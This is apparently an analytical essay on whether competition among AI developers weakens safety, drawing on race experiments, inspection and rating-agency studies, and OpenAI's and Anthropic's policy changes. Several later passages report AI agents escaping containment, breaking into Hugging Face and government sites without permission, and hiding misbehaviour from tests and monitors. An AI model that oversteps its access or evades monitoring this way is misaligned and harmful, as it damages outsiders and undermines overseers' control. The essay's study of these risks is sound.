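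Selection may also occur among investors. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. By the same logic, the investors who pay most for an AI company may be those who most underestimate its risks. This is conjecture, because they may instead expect faster growth or know something others don't. Anthropic advertises its caution and is valued at $965 billion, so advertising caution need not put investors off.

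### Can cautious companies keep up?

A company that is careless about safety may also be careless about engineering, and so might never reach the frontier. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that cutting corners is often competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries. These cases show that a reckless company can be competent, but because they were chosen from companies that survived, they don't show how often reckless companies fail. They also don't show whether Volkswagen and Boeing would have done better by being honest.

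Failures could also remove careless developers before they did much wider harm. Han and colleagues' model only partly includes this effect, because a setback ruins the unsafe team but its safe rival still gets none of the prize. If a surviving rival could carry on and collect the prize, unsafe development would spread only when the risk of a setback was below about 59%, compared with 78% in the original model. Teams would gain from developing unsafely at any risk below about 58%, so imitation would hardly ever lead them to act against their own interests.

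This protects the public only if the careless company suffers first and the harm stops there. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the immediate victim was an outsider. About a week apart from OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its reputation for caution had not prevented this. Both companies paused some of their evaluations but kept competing.

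Anthropic's success is better evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument, in which cautious companies steadily lose customers, capital and staff. By October, more of the American businesses in Kharazian's data were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's caution may have helped, since businesses want reliable systems and many researchers want to work for a company they trust.

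Polborn's model, however, predicts that cautious companies will stay in the contest by matching the risks their rivals take. Anthropic's position at the frontier is consistent with that too. The two explanations differ on whether the company keeps stricter precautions than its rivals when doing so becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This fits the matching explanation, although one policy change could have other causes. By September, the company was also promising to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

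It is hard even to say which developer is the least cautious. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to such warnings by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposed mandatory outside audits. A company's leaders can sincerely fear the danger while its lobbyists oppose rules that would slow the company down, so neither the leaders' statements nor their fears reliably indicate how much risk the company will take.

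## Has competition been shown to lower safety?

The models of racing only show what follows from their assumptions. Comparing how people or firms behave with more and with less competition would give better evidence. This is hard for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and they all compete. Researchers have instead put people and language models into an artificial AI race, and economists have studied other fields in which some participants faced more competition than others.

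### People in an artificial AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, paired people online and asked them to act as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

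Only winners risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The table gives the average number of points that players would earn under these rules if they never changed their choice.

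| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **10%** | 59 each | Unsafe 109, Safe 5 | 61 each |
| **60%** | 59 each | Unsafe 49, Safe 5 | 27 each |
| **90%** | 59 each | Unsafe 12, Safe 5 | 7 each |

At the two higher levels, a pair did far better by staying safe. But a player whose rival is Safe for nine rounds can turn a tie into a win with one Unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. With a maximum of 60%, the expected payoff rises to about 103, so the temptation is nearly the same.

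Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

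The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, other characteristics, and the influence of paired players on each other.

The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The clearest was that participants followed their rivals. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This estimate pools all the pairs, including some that settled into Unsafe play early. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

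The evidence on falling behind is more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

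A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group without competition, such as people developing a technology alone or for a payment that did not depend on beating someone. It therefore cannot show that competition made people act less safely, because someone working alone might also have chosen Unsafe for the extra points. The experiment also left out harm to others, since a setback hurt only the winner.

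Fernández Domingos and Han cite several other experiments that varied the contest itself. People often took more risk when the winner took a larger share of the prize, or when they had little chance of winning. These results fit the idea that a decisive race encourages recklessness, but the experiments seldom included a risky choice that both speeds up progress and lets danger build up.

### Language models in the same race

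Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

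Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly adjusted. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was nearly useless for GPT-5-nano, which responded more to its position in the race. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three.

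The models' choices also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The choices may also reflect confusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

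Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as groups grew from three players to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chose Safe, each player gained a third of a point per round in a group of three but lost a fifth of a point in a group of five. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of different payoffs. Like the human experiment, it also had no group without competition.

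### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Vehicle inspection comes closer to a real test. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the pollution from a dirty car mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year, and a station that lost a driver also lost that driver's repair work.

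Bennett and colleagues compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage, they found that an extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. The average pass rate was 93%, so the increase equals only about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Two comparisons suggest that competition caused this small effect. Stations that served only their own fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when many other stations were nearby. The rules also made it easier to cheat on cars built before 2001. Each rival raised the pass rate for those cars by 0.25 points but made almost no difference for newer cars.

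New stations reacted most to competition. Each nearby rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established stations. With no rivals nearby, new stations were slightly stricter than established ones. They had few regular customers and were desperate to win some, which apparently explains their leniency better than carelessness does. Around 40% of them closed within a year. For AI, this would suggest monitoring struggling new companies at least as closely as reckless ones.

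The effect can be much larger where there was little competition before. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied vehicle inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area. About half the areas had a single firm. Between 2013 and 2024, the government sought extra firms for 13 areas, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. The economists used 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same vehicles and the same firms before and after a rival arrived.

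A new rival raised the share of vehicles that passed at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. They began relaxing their standards at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps to gain a reputation for easy passes while drivers still had no alternative.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a rival had entered. Traffic accidents did not measurably increase, even though firms had also become more lenient about brakes and other safety features. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers find out about a mechanical fault anyway and either repair it or drive more carefully. Accidents have many causes, so a small increase may also have gone undetected. Still, one would expect this contrast if customers act to reduce risks to themselves but not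 to strangers.

The first rival caused most of the harm, and later ones added little. This helps explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had a choice. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection firms, they also found almost no effect, although there was other evidence of widespread cheating. A study of a market that already has several firms can therefore miss most of the harm from competition.

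The Chilean pattern resembles Polborn's model, in which the risk jumps when a second company enters and then falls slightly as more join. In Gan's model, by contrast, going from three companies to two lowers the risk substantially. If AI worked like vehicle inspection in Chile, a merger between two of the five main American developers would do little for safety. The comparison is loose, though, because an inspection firm cannot win a lasting lead by being first.

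Competition made the Chilean inspections less effective, but they still reduced emissions. The researchers estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be if one firm did all the inspections in each area. With no inspections, emissions would be about 56% higher.

In AI, the closest parallel is a developer that chooses and pays the firm that tests its models. The testing firm would know that the developer might switch to a rival tester after a strict verdict. A looser parallel is a customer who wants an AI system that accepts more requests, including some that could harm other people.

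### Competition between rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the economists could compare industries.

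Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound. At the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

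Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable. A rating agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason not to risk its reputation for one client, and competition from a rival reduces those profits. Borrowers could not hide a bad rating, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid. The same argument could apply to an AI developer whose reputation for caution brings in customers. If a price war cut its profits, protecting that reputation would be worth less.

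The design is weaker because Fitch did not expand at random. It might have grown faster in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and they also predicted its later growth from its position in 1995 alone. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with further controls. The opposing view is that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. The evidence from Chile is stronger because it covers the same firms before and after a change that the government made on a known date.

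The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient itself, so the older agencies did not simply match its standards.

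### Where competition improved quality

Competition has made some judgements more accurate. A single agency, A.M. Best, used to rate the financial strength of insurance companies. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that the ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered that market. They also cite positive effects of competition among equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy.

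The analysts' incentives are very different from a credit rating agency's. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, while a rating agency is paid by the company it rates. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, and until then an inaccurate rating can look reasonable.

The insurance case is harder to explain in this way, and it shows that a second rival does not always start a race to the bottom. Competition made Chile's inspection firms worse, and a more likely reason is that drivers mainly wanted leniency from an inspection. The starting point may also matter, since A.M. Best had no competitor to keep it alert, whereas Moody's and Standard & Poor's already had each other. However, Chile's inspection firms also started as monopolies.

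For AI, these cases support Tsoy's prediction that competition for customers reduces everyday errors, at least those that customers can check quickly.

### Scientists in a hurry

Inspectors and rating agencies compete to please customers, but AI developers also compete to be first, as scientists do. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a public database with standard measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Researchers cannot manipulate that measure.

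Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each protein would attract from facts known before work on its structure began, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already been written about it. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this estimate, with unpromising ones at the 10th. About 10% of the promising projects turned into a race between teams, compared with 6% of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average would be in the bottom quarter.

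Adjusting for protein size and complexity, in case the most important proteins are simply the hardest to study, barely changed the result. Comparing projects led by the same scientist reduced the quality gap to about half a standard deviation and left a difference in speed too small to distinguish from chance.

A group of publicly funded researchers provides a better check. Their job was to map a wide range of proteins, and they cared less about being first. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. In this group, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which is the expected result if competition was part of the cause. The two economists also ran a survey experiment in which they varied how competitive a project sounded. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality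 checks if they expected more competition.

This rushing happened even though second place was worth quite a lot. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. So people can hurry even when a contest is not winner-take-all. If the same is true of AI, developers might cut corners even in a market with several lasting leaders, though probably less than in a race with one winner.

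Scientists rushed even though others could see good measurements of the finished structure's quality, because the credit for being first was separate from the credit for being careful. Publishing safety test results might likewise do little to slow AI developers if customers and investors mainly reward the first release.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. An AI developer can likewise often repair a rushed product with an update a few weeks after release, but not if the first failure is a catastrophe.

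### What carries over to AI

The table compares these settings with frontier AI on the features that seem to matter most.

| Setting | Who bears the harm | When poor quality shows | Existing oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Vehicle emissions tests** | Mostly the public | Seldom, unless an audit finds it | Licences and state audits |
| **Corporate credit ratings** | Investors | Often years later | Official recognition of agencies |
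| **Protein structures** | Later researchers and their funders | When scientists deposit their data | Journals require the data |
| **Frontier AI** | Customers for everyday errors; the public for misuse and catastrophes | Soon for common errors; perhaps only after a disaster for rare ones | Many precautions are voluntary |

Frontier AI involves hidden flaws and harm to outsiders, as some of the older cases did, and its developers are rewarded for being first, as the biologists were. Competition therefore probably weakens at least some of the precautions that protect outsiders.

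Not all competitive misconduct does much harm. Bennett and colleagues describe research finding that American liver transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and did so more where they had more competitors. Because rival centres exaggerated too, patients ended up in roughly the same order as if every centre had been honest. If AI companies all exaggerated their test scores, the effects might cancel out too. But if they all shortened their safety tests, each shorter test would add to the danger.

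The size of the effect on AI safety is harder to estimate. New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 audits of vehicle inspection stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations still cheated, but they risked losing their licences. The study of government ratings found that stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings for market share. An AI developer that shortens a voluntary test breaks no law, so competition could have a larger effect on AI safety than on vehicle inspections.

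On the other hand, inspection stations compete mostly by being lenient, while an AI developer can win customers with a better product. A developer also has more to lose from a major accident than a garage has from passing one more polluting car. Since some differences suggest a larger effect in AI and others a smaller one, nobody can turn Chile's 10 percentage points into an estimate for AI.

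## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

How AI developers behave is more direct evidence than the behavior of garages or rating agencies, but it is hard to interpret. A company may say that competition drove a decision, outsiders may infer that it did, or competition may be one cause among several. Most of the public record since 2025 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish detailed safety policies and announce changes to them.

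### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a wholly new kind of threat, also needs them during development.

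The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards there. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

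The clause explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards because of competition, but it does not show that the company has done so.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and 95 of them could get it from a rival's unprotected system. OpenAI's safeguards then stop five people instead of 100, so relaxing them does much less additional harm. The argument is weaker for accidents. If an OpenAI model escaped the company's control, a rival's carelessness would not make that accident less harmful. The clause applies both to malicious users and to models that misbehave on their own.

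OpenAI's promise to keep stronger precautions than its rival limits the damage but still lets it weaken them a lot. If OpenAI's precautions scored 10 on some scale and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and keep its promise, provided it met the other conditions. The least careful developer would then determine how far OpenAI could lower its precautions, much as the most eager company determines the risk in Polborn's model.

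Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other developers' systems already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but this judgement does not require the special announcement that the clause does.

### Shorter tests and missing documents

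That same month, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Without published testing times for each model, outsiders cannot tell how much shorter the reviews became or whether they got worse as a result.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives a technical reason for changing how it tests its models. Advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that could keep up. Experts still carry out slower studies, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", to check that the automated tests measure the right things. A small update may need less testing than a new model, and a computer can run tests in an hour that once took a team a week. Competition is therefore an inferred cause of the shorter reviews, though a plausible one, because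 rivals' releases give a company a reason to release more often.

Anthropic also moved in October 2024 from a full assessment after every three months' worth of improvements to one after every six, unless a large increase in computing power required one sooner, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company said the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of other work. A longer interval can allow better tests, but more changes accumulate between them.

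Some safety documents came late or not at all. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a summary of the model's tests and limits, in April 2025, about three weeks after the model became publicly available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, the company's equivalent of a model card, because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Neither company blamed competition. A rush to release would explain a late document, but so would loose rules about which releases need one. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves unclear cases to the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

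### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. An earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original version as a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. From October 2024, the policy also included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because the risk Anthropic added would be small.

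On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with two lists. The first contains precautions it plans to take whatever others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. The second contains recommendations for what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

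In the policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which no company can get the result it wants by acting alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument that competition selects for less cautious developers. Anthropic added that the situation it described "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It weakened its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, and such expectations are enough to start a race to the bottom.

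Anthropic's accompanying announcement (2026) gives a fuller explanation, with competition as one of several causes. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of building certain safeguards alone. According to a RAND report it cites, the strictest level of security for a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

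A monopolist would also face the ambiguous tests and the security problem. Anthropic reports that it put its current level of safeguards in place on its own and at a reasonable cost. This is some evidence that competition has not yet made serious precautions unaffordable, though the company expects the next levels to be much harder.

The new policy includes promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

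| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it still believes it has a significant lead |
| **All close competitors can make a strong case for safety** | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
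| **A close competitor is careless** | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list but follows from the gap between the others. It is also the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader with a small lead over a hostile rival takes few precautions. A leader far enough ahead can take full precautions, much as in the first row. Anthropic's commitments are thus roughly what the theory predicts a company would do anyway.

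In that last case, Anthropic would still have to explain itself. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other systems are dangerous too, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. The revision therefore requires Anthropic to disclose more, although it weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

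OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its safeguards, so it should keep them in place when it cannot tell. Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that it is well ahead, so it may continue when it cannot tell. Developers often know little about each other's precautions, so this difference could matter more than the wording of either promise.

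### Evaluators who cannot keep up

Outside evaluators test some frontier models before release. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, so they cannot finish large tests before the release date.

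Axios links this to the race to get models to market, but other causes would exist without a race. Larger tests use more computing power, and many models now score so highly on standard tests that the results provide little information. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder test based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running it. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, so their behaviour in a test is a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

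Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, attributes short testing periods and limited access to evaluators' dependence on companies that give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A developer in a close race loses more from each extra week of testing than a monopolist would, though a monopolist could impose the same limits.

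The testers' accounts are credible evidence that outside scrutiny became harder, but Axios does not systematically compare their testing time across companies. The accounts also cannot show how much internal testing a developer did in the same weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest evidence against a simple race to the bottom comes from OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes how a model that could work on a task for a long time misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access.

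A larger pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, the company disclosed that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown, neither of which concerns a rival: the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

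OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If those models took up half of a company's computing power, monitoring them would require another tenth of the total. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security controls. A developer that cared only about speed would not have accepted these burdens unless it feared that an accident would set it back more. The monitoring may not be fully reliable. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, research by Anthropic and others has shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its goals.

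OpenAI had already promised some of this restraint in its 2025 framework, which requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI believed Astra might have reached that level, and it continued smaller training runs to study the danger. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that its own protections prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies slowed or restricted some releases, for example by giving selected partners access first, but neither stopped developing new models.

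In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

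During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so commercial pressure may have favoured the delay. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump to sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible, though its safety staff could have been entirely sincere.

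On the day of the delay, OpenAI also published early guidelines for safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration because AI systems change in unexpected ways as they become more capable. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

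OpenAI mentions competition mainly when describing the disadvantages of its restraint. Sam Altman said in September that shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November 30 proposal for shared standards, he and Greg Brockman credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But the company also describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal.

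Pressure may also come from investors. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow in national security, argues that planned stock market listings at valuations above a trillion dollars give Anthropic and OpenAI strong reasons not to slow down. AI stocks fell in September after the companies' leaders called for a joint slowdown. Altman nevertheless said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

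OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down, but they came after its own systems had caused trouble. They fit a model in which a company becomes careful once it sees that an accident could hurt it. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would take precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared or that mainly threaten other people.

### Rivals that share safety work

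Developers also help each other with safety, although the economics of public goods suggests they will do too little of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on the safeguards its members use and the known limits of each. These safeguards include removing dangerous material from training data and making a model forget what it has learned about dangerous subjects. Sharing existing work costs a company much less than starting new research for everyone's benefit, so such sharing does not show that companies do enough research in total.

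Some safety practices have spread by imitation. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic claims that its first policy, published in September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. This is plausible given the timing and the later borrowing that OpenAI acknowledges, but all three companies also faced the same new risks and public concern.

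Weaker promises might spread the same way. Anthropic added an exception for when rivals are careless, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, since both were responding to the same problem.

### Why the record lacks a comparison

Measuring how competition affects safety would require knowing how these companies would have behaved without rivals, but every frontier developer has rivals. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, but a monopolist might have paused for two months, or might not have paused at all because nobody would have compared it with a more careful company.

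Comparing the same company over time does not isolate the effect of competition. OpenAI had fewer strong rivals when it released GPT-4 than in 2026, but its models were also much less capable, its tests were less automated and governments were paying less attention. More dangerous models could lead a company to do more safety work even while competition held that work back, and better tools could shorten its testing even if it had no rivals.

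The public record is also selective. A company has good reason to announce a pause and to keep quiet about a test it skipped. Journalists look for failures and conflicts, so they may miss a month of uneventful testing. A count of reported cases of caution and carelessness would mostly measure what companies and reporters choose to publish.

Better data would help, though each kind has its own weakness.

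| Data for each company | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Testing time for each release** | Whether tests get shorter when a rival is close | Automation can shorten tests without weakening them |
| **Share of computing power spent on safety** | Whether safety work keeps pace with capability research | Companies may count ordinary product work as safety |
| **Outside evaluators' time and access** | Whether independent scrutiny shrinks before a rushed release | Less access may reflect secrecy or security concerns |
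| **Every delayed or cancelled release, with the reason** | How often companies show restraint that they never announce | Companies can choose the most flattering reason |

With data on testing times, researchers could compare releases that followed soon after a rival's with releases that did not. Suppose five developers each released six major models a year, half of them within a month of a rival's release, and testing times typically varied by about ten days. A year of data would cover only 30 releases, and an average difference of less than about a week between the two groups would be hard to distinguish from chance.

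Such a comparison could still mislead, because a new method or a new generation of chips might allow several companies to release models at the same time and also change how much testing they need. The Chilean study was more convincing because the government decided when a rival could enter. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rival's setback with an unrelated cause, such as a power failure at its main data centre. If the other developers then tested their next models for longer, weaker competition would be the most likely explanation.

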